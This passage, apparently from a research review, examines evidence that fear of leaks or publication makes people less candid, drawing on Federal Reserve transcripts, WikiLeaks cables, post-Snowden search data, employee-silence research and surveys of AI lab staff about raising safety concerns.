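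*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment. The researchers contacted 827 Swiss internet users up to 19 times over six weeks, and each time randomly decided whether each participant would see a description of how companies and governments collect people's digital traces. When participants saw more of this information than usual, they felt less comfortable sharing opinions online, looking things up and giving out personal information. But participants who saw more of it over the whole six weeks weren't reliably less comfortable than those who saw less.

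One explanation is that the effect of such reminders wears off quickly. If so, people might say less in a lab's channels after a leak makes the news, then return to normal within weeks if nothing else has changed. Another is that most participants had similar totals by chance, which would make a lasting effect hard to detect. Either way, the study measured comfort, and people often say things they are uncomfortable saying.

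Other recent experiments that Festic and colleagues summarize had mixed results. Stoycheff (2023) showed 540 Americans website notices about either tracking or content moderation. Both provoked negative feelings, but only the tracking notice had a chilling effect. Strycharz and Segijn (2024) found that the effect of tracking by advertisers depended on how the advertisers collected the data, and that the effect was more common in the United States than in the Netherlands. Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) gave 500 mostly female Austrian students different kinds of knowledge about surveillance, and none significantly changed their behavior. So learning about surveillance does not reliably have a chilling effect, even in experiments designed to detect one.

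### Recorded meetings and AI assistants

AI notetakers turn speech into searchable documents, so staff who move risky conversations from chat to calls to avoid leaving a record would lose that protection. Recent experiments on meeting software have mostly not measured whether people speak differently when a notetaker is running.

*MeetScript* (2023) tested an interactive live transcript for video meetings. Its developers randomly assigned 80 people, in small groups, to meetings with the tool, ordinary Zoom meetings, or Zoom meetings with the transcription service Otter.ai. They were interested in participation and the mental effort of following a transcript. Because some groups were transcribed and others were not, the design could have tested candor if participants had been given something awkward to disclose.

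*Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026) describes an AI agent that talked to team members before their meetings. Members divided the speaking time more evenly after using it, and one "tried to let other members speak more". Equal speaking time is a poor measure of candor, because people can all speak for the same amount of time and still avoid the same subject.

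Some people may find it easier to criticise a meeting to software than to a person. In the design study *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025), participants said they answered honestly when a virtual co-host asked how a meeting was going. They preferred its questions to having it read their faces. But their honesty is self-reported, and at a company their answers would become another record that could leak.

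*AutoMeet* (2025) includes a non-experimental survey of 41 people about recording engineering meetings to produce automatic minutes. Most said they would agree to being recorded. When asked for reasons against it, 12 mentioned personal or confidential data, four mentioned a general unease, and four mentioned deliberate misuse of the recordings. The question included a promise that the company would delete each recording after processing and use it for nothing else. A lab facing a lawsuit may be unable to make that promise. Someone who agrees to be recorded may still speak more cautiously once the recording starts.

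### What carries over to an AI lab

Because the Zurich and factory experiments used random assignment, they are strong evidence that visibility caused the changes. They don't show how large the effect would be elsewhere, and its direction depended on what the observers rewarded. In Zurich, observers rewarded confidence and consistency, so participants showed false confidence and were reluctant to change their votes. Observers who gave credit for changing one's mind might see less of both, but newspaper readers can't be relied on to give that credit.

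These experiments also leave out the uncertainty of leaks. The Zurich students knew exactly what the observer would see, and the observer learned the right answer within minutes. A researcher posting in a company channel has to guess whether anyone outside will read her message, and a reader may judge her long before anyone knows whether she was right. None of the experiments varied the probability of exposure, so they can't show how likely it must be before people start to hold back.

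The stakes were much smaller than at an AI lab. A Zurich student earned about 47 Swiss francs plus a show-up fee, while a lab employee could lose her job or damage a company whose shares she owns. The effect can't simply be scaled up, though, because she also has stronger reasons to speak. While nobody is harmed when two students pick the wrong jar, she may believe that a bad release could hurt a great many people.

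How long colleagues work together also matters. Fehrler and Hughes reshuffled their groups every round so that nobody could return a favor. At a lab, people may work together for years. That can build enough trust for someone to admit that she is unsure, or it can make her hesitate because everyone remembers when she held up a launch for nothing. The factory workers did have lasting colleagues and used the curtain to cooperate, but they were hiding a faster way to assemble USB data cards, not doubts about risk.

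Participants had no legal duties like those of a lab employee, who may be bound by a confidentiality agreement, a lawyer's instruction to preserve her messages, or a duty to report an incident. When she avoids writing something down, she may be acting out of fear or on a lawyer's advice. The experiments can't distinguish these motives because the participants had no lawyers advising them.

These experiments also gave people few other ways to communicate. The earlier model predicts that speakers will switch to the phone before they fall silent, but a student in Zurich had only one chat window and couldn't ring her partner. A lab could run a better test on its own staff by recording a random half of its routine risk reviews. It could ask each reviewer privately beforehand what worried her, then count how many of those worries she raised in the meeting, how many she took to someone afterwards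 and how many she dropped. The private answers would also be written records, so the lab would have to persuade reviewers that those wouldn't leak either.

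## Records from before and after exposure rules changed

The US Federal Reserve once came close to running such a test by accident. Its rate-setting committee consists of seven governors in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks. From the 1970s, staff taped the committee's meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed that no full record survived. Staff recorded over the tapes, but only after typing out nearly every word, and they kept a copy of the transcripts.

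Most members learned about the archive on a conference call in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts after a delay of five years. Members assumed it would do the same with future transcripts, and it formally adopted that policy in February 1995. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought they were speaking privately with what they said when they knew the public would eventually read it. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that members would stop airing half-formed ideas. He feared the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements" (quoted by Hansen and colleagues).

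### Disagreeing with the chairman

Members of this committee often objected to a proposal and then voted for it, so their votes are a poor guide to disagreement. For *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) instead used transcripts of meetings from 1989 to 1997 to code whether each speaker agreed with the interest rate Greenspan proposed. At each meeting, everyone else gave an opinion after he made his proposal, including those who had no vote that day.

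Disagreement was more common in discussion than in official votes. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, reports that in those years 12% of voters and 19% of non-voters disagreed aloud with the proposed rate, while only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. Meade originally published the first two figures as 28% and 34%, and corrected them after two other economists pointed out an error. She reported that her conclusions still held.

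Meade and Stasavage found that members were less likely to disagree with Greenspan aloud after 1993, even after allowing for the state of the economy and the Fed's own inflation forecasts. As they expected, the new rule did not change how members voted, since the Fed had always published the votes. The data also fit their prediction that members would become less likely to object aloud and then vote yes, since outsiders could now see the contradiction.

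The second check suggests which disagreements disappeared. Someone who objects and then votes yes probably has a mild objection, or one her colleagues can talk her out of. She would drop those objections first if she wanted to look consistent. At an AI lab, the equivalent might be a tester who thinks a release is probably fine but has one result she can't explain.

A weakness of comparing the years before and after 1993 is that the economy also changed, and Greenspan may have become more dominant. Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed’s transparency didn’t hurt its deliberations*, examined transcripts from 1978 to 2007 and found that leadership had the greatest effect on how members deliberated. Meade and Stasavage studied only meetings that Greenspan chaired, so a change of chairman can't explain their result, but a change in his authority could.

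In later work with a longer record, Iaryczower and colleagues also found that disagreement fell after the change. They collected 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008, and counted a disagreement whenever a member's preferred rate differed from the chair's by at least a quarter of a percentage point. Governors disagreed 29% of the time before the change. Afterwards, the rate of disagreement fell by about 10 percentage points for governors and about 4 for regional presidents.

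### Newer and longer-serving members

Hansen and colleagues looked for gains as well as losses. To quantify 26,645 statements, they relied partly on a topic model, an algorithm that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, without needing labels for them. The model sorted the committee's vocabulary into 40 topics, some recognisably about inflation or trade, and estimated how much of each member's speech went to each topic. They then used Meade's hand-coded disagreements to find which topics members dwelt on when they disagreed with Greenspan, which let them estimate how likely any speech was to contain dissent.

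In a simple comparison of the four years before and after the change, the average member made one fewer statement per meeting when discussing what to do about interest rates, down from 6.3. She also asked 29% fewer questions, but spoke 30% more words and quoted 45% more numbers. Meade and Stasavage similarly describe prepared statements replacing interruptions and off-the-cuff remarks. However, the Fed also began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed some of the interruptions.

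To get around such problems, Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers, whom they expected exposure to change most, with veterans. Their equation, for any measure of a member's speech at a given meeting, was

speech = member + meeting + η·experience + φ·(after 1993 × experience) + error

The "member" term is that person's usual level, so a naturally talkative member doesn't distort the result. The "meeting" term accounts for anything that affected everyone in the room, such as a recession or a new editing policy. The coefficient η allows for change as people gain experience, which Hansen and colleagues measured in years spent working in the Federal Reserve system. φ is how much the effect of a year of experience changed after 1993. For numbers quoted in the discussion of the economy, φ was −0.21. So the gap between a newcomer and a colleague with 20 more years of experience shifted by about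 four numbers per meeting (20 × 0.21), when the average member had been quoting about eight.

The table shows how newcomers changed relative to those veterans, as a percentage of the average before the rules changed. Members held the two discussions one after the other at each meeting.

| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Statements made | No clear change | −34% |
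| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
| Numbers quoted | +48% | +78% |
| Share of speech about data | +24% | No clear change |
| Concentration on a few topics | No clear change | +9% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | Not measured | +3.5% |

Members spend weeks preparing for the discussion of the economy. After 1993, newcomers brought more data to it and covered topics that their colleagues hadn't, as the discipline effect predicts. In the discussion of interest rates, Greenspan spoke first and members had to respond on the spot. There newcomers asked fewer questions, stuck to fewer topics and agreed with him more, as the conformity effect predicts. The effect in the last row of the table is about three percentage points, which is sizable given that only about 15% of the opinions in Meade's data were disagreements.

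The same split might occur at a lab whose staff expected exposure. The written evaluation of a new model could improve, with more tests and clearer numbers, while staff say less in the meeting that decides on its release.

Hansen and colleagues also tried to work out whether the gain outweighed the loss. They measured a member's influence by whether her colleagues later spoke about her topics, giving more weight to colleagues who were influential themselves. Relative to veterans, newcomers' influence on what the committee discussed at the next meeting rose by 1% to 6%, and their influence on Greenspan rose by 2% to 12%, depending on the measure of similarity between speeches. Hansen and colleagues conclude that discipline was at least as strong as conformity, but they don't claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

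This kind of influence is better evidence that someone prepared well than that they spoke candidly. A newcomer who brings new figures on house prices may get everyone talking about house prices without revealing that she thinks the chairman is wrong.

Some of the individual results are also less certain than they look in the table. Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis using a false date for the rule change, October 1990. Newcomers' use of numbers in the discussion of the economy appeared to rise by 47.5%, almost exactly as much as after the real change, although the estimate was too noisy to distinguish from zero. The estimate of dissent passed this check because it barely changed at the false date. But when they replaced that estimate with Meade and Stasavage's hand-coded disagreements, the difference between newcomers and veterans was in the same direction but no longer statistically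 significant.

Both studies find more scripted talk and some loss of dissent, but they differ on whose dissent fell. Meade and Stasavage report a fall across the committee. In the text-based estimates, the average chance of dissent hardly changed, but newcomers became more agreeable relative to veterans. Meade and Stasavage concentrated on dissent, so better preparation would not have shown up in their main result. That largely explains why they report only a drawback while the other study also reports a benefit.

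### Disagreement outside the meeting

The transcripts can't show what members said elsewhere. Swank, Swank and Visser predicted that a committee forced to publish its debates would hold the real ones beforehand, and there are signs of this at the Fed. Governors cast 204 dissenting votes between 1957 and 1993 but only four in the next 20 years, according to figures in Calomiris (2020). Calomiris argues that members negotiate potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. But the new rule can't be the whole explanation, since votes were already public and Meade and Stasavage found no effect on them up to 1997.

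Hansen and colleagues think the whole committee is unlikely to meet in secret, because the Fed follows a policy close to the federal open-government law. But they quote a former governor, Laurence Meyer, who recalled that the chairman used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. The regional presidents, who work in other cities, had fewer such chances to talk with him. This could be why disagreement fell more than twice as much among governors as among presidents. It could also be that governors care more about their reputations, as Iaryczower and colleagues estimate they do. Nobody transcribed the chairman's visits, so we can't tell how much of the missing disagreement members expressed there. If a governor did object during a visit, she was still candid with the person who mattered most, but the other 17 members didn't hear her objection.

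The Bank of England has tried to keep the benefits of both privacy and publication. Its rate-setting committee spends one day in open-ended debate and a second day reading out prepared statements. In 2015 the Bank agreed to publish transcripts of only the second day, with an eight-year delay. Hansen and colleagues favour this arrangement because members do their thinking before the second day, so publication encourages them to prepare without discouraging them from thinking aloud.

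### How far the Fed resembles an AI lab

Publication at the Fed was certain but five years away, while a leak may happen at any time or not at all. The certainty should make the effect of publication larger than that of a possible leak, and the delay should make it smaller, so the Fed results are a poor guide to the size of any effect at a lab. A lawsuit that staff expect, in which lawyers will read the whole conversation years later, would be a closer match to the Fed's case than a press leak.

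Job security also differs. A full term lasts 14 years for a governor and five for a president. A lab employee who embarrasses her employer may have much less protection, so she could react more strongly to the risk of exposure.

The Fed case comes closer than most evidence from companies to isolating the effect of exposure from that of anti-leak measures, because the new rule exposed members' words without threatening to punish anyone for leaking. The change in how members spoke suggests that exposure alone can affect how people speak, even when they are senior, have secure jobs and know their words won't be published for five years.

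### Diplomatic cables after WikiLeaks

The 2010 release of American diplomatic cables, the reports that embassies send to Washington, was much more like a press leak. Chelsea Manning, a US Army soldier, leaked about a quarter of a million cables to the website WikiLeaks, which began releasing them that November. The people who wrote the cables had no warning, and some found their private assessments of foreign leaders in the newspapers.

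Officials immediately disagreed about the damage. "In the short run, we're almost out of business," an unnamed senior diplomat said in The Moscow Times' *U.S. Diplomats May Be Out in the Cold for a While* (2010), adding that it could take two to five years to rebuild trust. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, said the release would "not in any way interfere with American diplomacy", according to World Politics Review's *Wikileaks’ Chilling Effect on Diplomatic Communication*. A diplomat who wanted tougher action against leakers had reason to stress the harm, and Clinton had reason to play it down because she needed foreign governments to keep talking.

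The best later evidence comes from people who wrote cables. A former diplomat told NPR (WKNO, 2019) that people in Iraq had been harassed and threatened because published cables named them as embassy contacts. She and her colleagues became far more careful about what they wrote. When ordinary citizens spoke to her frankly about sensitive subjects, she said, she "didn't put their names in cables forever after". She generally treated government officials differently.

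Her account describes a narrower change than the predictions did. She withheld names to protect other people but kept reporting what they told her. Officials in Washington could no longer judge a source by name, which matters if two reports conflict. The equivalent at a lab would be an incident report that explains what went wrong but not who noticed it. Investigators could learn from it, though they would have trouble asking follow-up questions.

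The contacts themselves may have become less forthcoming. *WikiLeaks changed public perceptions*, a 2017 Gulf News retrospective, reports that foreign contacts became more cautious about what they told American diplomats. The cables wouldn't show what these contacts held back, because diplomats could record only what they heard.

No published study appears to have counted cables before and after the release, or compared their length, bluntness or classification. The leaked cables would make an excellent "before" sample, but most of those written since are still secret. A drop in frank cables would also be hard to attribute to the leak alone, because the government punished Manning severely, with a 35-year prison sentence that President Obama commuted in 2017. The punishment was aimed at leakers rather than at officials who wrote cables, but it came from those officials' own employer. The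 case therefore shows that some officials changed how they wrote after a large leak, but not how many did or how much Washington lost.

### Wikipedia and Google after the Snowden disclosures

Researchers have measured behavior much more carefully in a case that is less like a workplace. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the scale of online surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The leak matters here only because it told people that the government might be watching, which may have made them more careful about what they looked up.

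Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) compared traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism before and after June 2013. The study covered 48 articles, including "car bomb", "jihad" and "Taliban", according to The Washington Times (2016). Traffic fell, but summaries of the study differ on how much. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) gives a drop of nearly 30%, while Benton's *Snowden’s disclosures about NSA spying had a scary effect on free speech* gives 20%.

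In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2014) used Google's public data on the popularity of 282 search terms in 11 countries. They had people rate how sensitive each term was, including whether it might get the searcher into trouble with the government. Searches for the terms rated most likely to cause such trouble fell by roughly 10%. Priceonomics reports that Americans did not cut back on personally sensitive searches such as "escorts", though users in other countries did.

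One objection is that people may have lost interest in terrorism for other reasons. News about surveillance filled the headlines for months, and an article reposted by Strategic Study India (2016) suggests that it may have distracted readers from terrorism. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have made interest unusually high just before the June disclosures, so that it was bound to fall.

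The pattern of the declines is some evidence against distraction as the explanation. On Wikipedia, traffic fell further for the topics that survey respondents considered most privacy-sensitive, and distracted readers would have had no obvious reason to avoid those in particular. The same reasoning applies to Google searches, where Americans avoided terms that might interest the government but kept searching for embarrassing ones. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the terms that interest a security agency are also the ones whose popularity depends most on the news.

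Critics also questioned the size of the effect. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called it a "wild exaggeration" to report that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. It described the change as small but definite, and limited to the United States. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reported that the dip in searches lasted just a few months. Similarly, in a Swiss experiment by Festic and colleagues, reminders of surveillance had little lasting effect on how comfortable people felt. Penney preferred Wikipedia partly because it publishes detailed traffic figures for each article, whereas Google provides only an index. Tucker still describes the chilling effect as meaningful in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2021).

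In a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans, cited in Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real*, about 71% believed the government was monitoring Muslims' internet use, yet 89% said they had not changed what they did online. This is a different reason to doubt that knowing about surveillance makes people cautious, since this group should have been among the most cautious. They may have been unwilling to tell a stranger that they were avoiding certain websites, which would itself be a chilling effect. But they had long expected to be watched, and may also have got used to it. Staff at a lab where leaks are common might get used to them in the same way, so the first leak could make people hold back more than the tenth would.

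Deciding what to read is very different from deciding whether to speak up. Someone who avoids reading about car bombs usually gives up very little, whereas a researcher who says nothing about a dangerous model may be neglecting her job and her conscience. She also risks more by speaking, since her name is on the message. The studies measured totals, so they can't show whether many people became slightly more careful or a few stopped altogether. They also can't show whether anyone found the same information elsewhere. The article that Strategic Study India reposted cites a survey in which 14% of respondents said they were talking face to face more often, which would be a shift to another channel.

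The Snowden studies may be most relevant to what staff read at work. If a lab responds to a leak by logging who opens which documents, an employee may avoid opening another team's incident report in case it leaks the following week and her name is on the list. She would then know of fewer problems to speak candidly about. This effect would come from the anti-leak measure, and people watching the lab's discussion channels would not see it.

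## Surveys and interviews about staying silent

Transcripts and traffic figures can show that people said or read less, but not what they were thinking, so researchers usually have to ask people why they kept quiet. Management scholars have been asking employees for decades. They call raising a concern at work "voice" and withholding one "silence". In the review *Employee Voice and Silence*, Morrison (2023) distinguishes silence from having nothing to say, though the two look the same to an observer.

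### Psychological safety as a survey score

Edmondson measured psychological safety by asking team members to rate, on a seven-point scale, how accurately seven statements described their team. One is "It is safe to take a risk on this team." Others cover whether members can raise tough issues, whether the team holds mistakes against people, and whether it is hard to ask for help. A team's score is the average of its members' answers. Averaging makes sense only if members roughly agree, and Edmondson checked that they did.

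Edmondson found that members' confidence in their manufacturing team's ability to do its job did not predict learning behavior, such as asking for feedback and discussing errors, once she controlled for psychological safety. A lab team's confidence in its ability is therefore no sign that it discusses its mistakes.

The link between psychological safety and learning holds across many workplaces. *Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups. Those with higher psychological safety scores tended to share more information, learn more and perform better. The link with performance remained after accounting for how well people got on with their boss and how engaged they were in their work. *Questions about Psychological Safety Answered*, a plain-language summary of the meta-analysis, lists support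 from colleagues and a clear understanding of one's job among the things that may increase psychological safety.

Most studies of this kind survey people once, and often the same people rate both how psychologically safe their team is and how well it performs. A team may feel safe because it is doing well. So the meta-analysis is good evidence that candor and psychological safety are correlated, but weaker evidence that raising one would raise the other.

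Counting reports of trouble can't replace a survey. Edmondson expected better-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors, but in a 1996 study of eight units, they recorded more. The most likely explanation was that their nurses were more willing to report errors. If a lab's incident reports doubled after a change in its rules, its staff might be having more accidents or admitting to more of them.

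Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) measured voice and silence separately, since someone can raise many small concerns and withhold the one that matters. Psychological safety was more closely related to silence, while people's belief that they could influence events was more closely related to voice. In the earlier model, psychological safety concerns k, the downside of speaking inside the firm, and perceived influence concerns v, the value of speaking. A lab could convince its researchers that nobody will punish them for speaking and still hear little from them if they think the launch date is fixed.

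### What employees keep from their bosses

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 people from a range of industries. 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. They most often kept quiet about the competence of a colleague or manager, or about problems in how the organisation worked. Others withheld disagreements with company decisions, complaints about pay, and ethical concerns.

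The most common reason for staying silent was fear of getting a bad reputation, for example as a troublemaker or complainer. The next most common were fear of damaging a relationship, a feeling that speaking up would achieve nothing, and fear of punishment. Some people also worried about harming someone else, such as a colleague who might get into trouble. Being labelled a complainer is much milder than being fired, so a promise not to fire anyone would not address the most common fear.

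Detert and Edmondson (2011) looked for the beliefs behind such fears in *Implicit Voice Theories*. They began with interviews with 190 employees of a large high-technology company, then wrote a questionnaire and tried it on other groups of workers. Five beliefs came up repeatedly:

- The boss helped create the current way of doing things and will take a suggestion as personal criticism.
- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
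- Going over the boss's head is disloyal.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of other people.
- Speaking up harms one's career.

People who held these beliefs more strongly stayed silent more often, even after Detert and Edmondson controlled for other influences on speaking up. The researchers call the beliefs "taken-for-granted". People absorb them from working in hierarchies generally and rarely test them on their current boss, so even a manager who has never punished dissent may hear little of it.

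Two of the five beliefs lead to behavior that the earlier model attributed to leaks. An employee who thinks she needs solid data will check her result before posting it, and may never post it. One who wants to avoid embarrassing her boss will phone him instead of writing in a channel that his superiors read. Employees could therefore raise doubts late, or in private calls, even in a year when nobody leaked anything. This behavior would point to leaks as the cause only if it changed when the risk of leaks changed.

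Researchers disagree about whether fear or futility matters more. Various fears dominated the 2003 interviews, but in a survey of American workers by Detert, Burris and Harrison (2010), people more often held back because speaking up seemed a waste of time than because it seemed dangerous. The kind of concern may explain some of the difference. Complaining to a boss about an inefficient form is mostly pointless, but criticizing his competence is mostly dangerous. A warning about an AI model could be both, since it may threaten a launch that the boss has promised and the company has already decided on.

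### Where outsiders come in

Neither Milliken and colleagues nor Detert and Edmondson list the press, the courts or the public among the main reasons for silence. This is some evidence that bosses and colleagues matter more than outsiders in keeping people quiet at ordinary firms. If 85% of people in ordinary jobs have kept quiet about an important concern, a similar figure from an AI lab would not be evidence about the effect of leaks.

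It is weak evidence about labs, though. The interviewers asked about talking to bosses, which people mostly did face to face, and newspapers would not have printed a pharmaceutical employee's opinion of her manager. People answering an open question also mention whatever comes to mind first. A researcher who habitually raises concerns by phone might not think of the leak that started the habit three years earlier.

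The nearest idea in this literature is "prosocial silence", which Van Dyne, Ang and Botero (2003) define as withholding information to benefit other people or the organisation. Their questionnaire measures whether an employee protects confidential information and resists pressure to reveal the organisation's secrets. An employee may be this discreet with outsiders and still be completely frank with her colleagues. The questionnaire does not cover withholding a warning from colleagues in case a plaintiff's lawyer obtains it. Someone who does that may believe she is being loyal, and she could rate her team as perfectly safe.

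### The legal claim that candor needs confidentiality

Governments have long argued that officials hold back when what they say might become public. In American law, this argument underlies the "deliberative process privilege", which lets federal agencies withhold some records of how they reached a decision. Anyone can request an agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but one exemption covers internal memos that the agency could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit, including memos protected by this privilege. To qualify for the privilege, a record must predate the decision and form part of the discussion that led to it. The privilege usually covers opinions and recommendations but not bare facts.

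In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court said that officials will not be candid with each other if every remark is "a potential item of discovery and front page news", and that their decisions will be worse as a result. The Court called this an "obvious realization" and cited no research for it. Wetlaufer had already objected in *Justifying Secrecy* (1990) that courts had accepted the claim without evidence. He doubted that officials are so timid, and argued that the prospect of disclosure could just as well improve their advice.

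Even where the privilege applies, it gives officials limited protection. A judge can override it in a lawsuit if the other side's need is great enough, and since 2016 agencies can't use it to refuse requests for records that are 25 or more years old. It also doesn't prevent leaks. Staff at an AI lab have even less protection, because a private company can keep its lawyers' confidential advice out of a lawsuit but has no general privilege for its own arguments about risk.

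### Interviews with British officials

Researchers could ask British officials about the claim directly after the Freedom of Information Act took full effect in January 2005. Departments can refuse a request if disclosure would inhibit "the free and frank provision of advice", but they generally have to weigh that harm against the public interest, and a regulator or tribunal can overrule them. Officials writing a memo therefore can't be sure whether it will come out, which makes them more like lab researchers than the Federal Reserve's members were, since those members knew that publication was coming.

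Hazell, Worthy and Glover (2010), in *Does FOI Work?*, interviewed officials across central government, journalists and people who had requested information. They found little evidence of a general chilling effect. Most officials thought the Freedom of Information Act had not changed the advice they gave. Some took more care over how they expressed themselves, and there were signs that a few politically sensitive discussions had moved off paper. Officials also had a reason to keep written records, because they could get into worse trouble for having no record of a decision than for having an embarrassing one.

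The reputation models described earlier leave out this last motive. A tester who warned against a release may badly want a written record of her warning in case the model causes harm, especially as a court case becomes more likely. The risk of exposure could then lead her to write more about her doubts, while her manager, who would have to explain why he ignored them, prefers to discuss them aloud.

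Some of the most senior people in government were gloomier. Tony Blair, whose government had passed the Act, called himself a "nincompoop" for it in his 2010 memoir and argued that governments need to debate in reasonable confidence. Gus O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, raised similar concerns with a parliamentary committee that reviewed the Act in 2012. The committee said it could not conclude with any certainty that a chilling effect existed, and it found no general harm to the conduct of public business. In 2016, a government-appointed commission judged that the Act was generally working well but wanted clearer protection for internal deliberation.

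The split between leaders and officials could mean that exposure affects leaders most, which fear of the press would explain better than career concerns would. But leaders also had the most to gain from a weaker Act, so there is some reason to doubt their testimony on this point.

### Officials who may not admit it or notice it

Officials had reasons to play the effect down. Civil servants have a duty to give frank advice and keep proper records, so admitting that the Act had made them less candid would mean admitting that they had neglected their jobs. They may also not know whether the Act changed how they write. Someone who joined in 2006 has only ever written memos under the Act, and someone who joined in 1990 may think her writing has become blander because she has matured.

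Interviews can miss most of an effect even when many of the people affected notice it and many of those will admit it. In an invented example, 40 of 100 officials have softened their advice, half of those 40 have noticed, and half of those who noticed will admit it. Interviewers would hear about the effect from only ten officials and could reasonably call it rare.

This objection doesn't establish the legal claim by itself, since it would explain away any failure to find a chilling effect. But it is a reason to prefer other kinds of evidence where they exist. The Federal Reserve transcripts showed a fall in open disagreement without relying on anyone to admit it. Researchers don't have access to a comparable archive of British advice, and thin records would also make it hard to compare advice from before and after the Act took effect in 2005. In July 2004, an official inquiry into the intelligence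 on Iraq criticised the informality of Blair's decision-making, so discussions were already leaving thin records before the Act.

Survey researchers can partly overcome people's reluctance to confess with a method called randomised response. Each person privately tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 60% say yes, the coin accounts for 50 percentage points, and the other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully. The true rate is therefore about 10/50, or 20%. Leaked answers would be fairly harmless because any yes could be due to the coin. However, the estimate is noisier, so researchers need to survey more people, and the method can't detect self-censorship that people haven't noticed in themselves.

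### What AI workers report

Lab staff have described their worries to outsiders in several projects since 2023. None of the published questions from those projects is about whether the risk of a leak makes people say less to their colleagues.

The best-known work of this kind is by Gladstone AI, a small company that the US State Department commissioned to study the dangers of advanced AI. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) sets out its conclusions. The project drew on conversations with more than 200 people, including researchers and executives at leading labs, cybersecurity experts and national security officials, according to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*. Some worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or Anthropic, but TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* does not report how many of the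 200 were lab staff or how Gladstone found them.

According to KRDO, Gladstone asked experts at the labs for their private estimates of the chance that an AI incident could have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024, and the answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Staff also criticised their own labs' security and safety precautions. One person thought a lab was too lax because it did not want to slow down.

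Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told TIME that many of these people expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they blew the whistle publicly. That explains why they avoided the press, but they may still have been using that influence to raise concerns at work. The interviews show that staff would tell a confidential outsider things they would not say in public, but they don't show whether managers had already heard the same things.

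*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a 2026 survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing their shares in the company.

The 82% figure covers more than silence about risk. The concern could be about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so someone who let an exaggerated sales claim pass would count. "AI workers" is also a much wider group than the staff of the leading labs, and it isn't clear how many people Movchan surveyed or how it recruited them. The figure is close to the 85% that Milliken and colleagues found in 2003, although their question was broader. The financial stakes look more specific to AI, since an employee whose shares haven't vested can lose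 a great deal by leaving early. Both reported fears concern employers, and either might come true if a leaked message identified the employee.

Smaller interview studies also find fear of the employer and a sense of futility. In 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns about AI companies, published *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, which draws on interviews with current and former lab insiders. Many did not know, understand or trust their company's system for reporting concerns, and some suspected that a report would achieve nothing. One said of the procedures that it "feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using them rather than dismissal. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and those who agree to talk to a whistleblowers' organisation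 are probably more dissatisfied than their colleagues.

*AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (University of Manchester, 2026) describes Alessia Vlasceanu's interviews with engineers further from the leading labs, in technology, finance, chipmaking and research. They could readily name ethical risks in what they built, but they described workplaces where "raising concerns costs you professionally" and complained of deadlines and tick-box compliance. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), based on 25 interviews with people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies, found that they struggled to get attention in firms organised around product launches and bore the risk of raising problems themselves. Leaks are unlikely to be the main reason for silence if even people hired to raise ethical problems feel exposed when they do so.

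People who take concerns outside their company have usually raised them internally first. AIWI reviewed six cases of named whistleblowers at AI and technology companies and found that all six had used internal channels beforehand. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* notes that about three quarters of people who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program had first raised the matter at work. Some leaks may therefore happen because people spoke candidly at work and nothing changed. But these figures cover only people who persisted, so they don't show how many others gave up after one conversation or never raised their concerns.

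A useful survey would ask staff about a specific recent concern, because general questions about culture get vague answers. It could ask whom they told, who else needed to know, and why they told no one else, with separate options for the boss's reaction, futility, the press, a lawsuit, and being suspected of leaking. The last three would separate worries about exposure from worries about anti-leak measures, which "it felt professionally risky" lumps together.

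AIWI has come closest to surveying lab employees about whether the risk of leaks keeps them silent. It designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey covers what concerns people have, what stops them speaking up and which channels they would use. Leaks are not a listed topic, but they could come up as a barrier to speaking up. The core section takes five minutes, and every question is optional. The survey includes trivial questions that only an insider could answer, to keep out impostors. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

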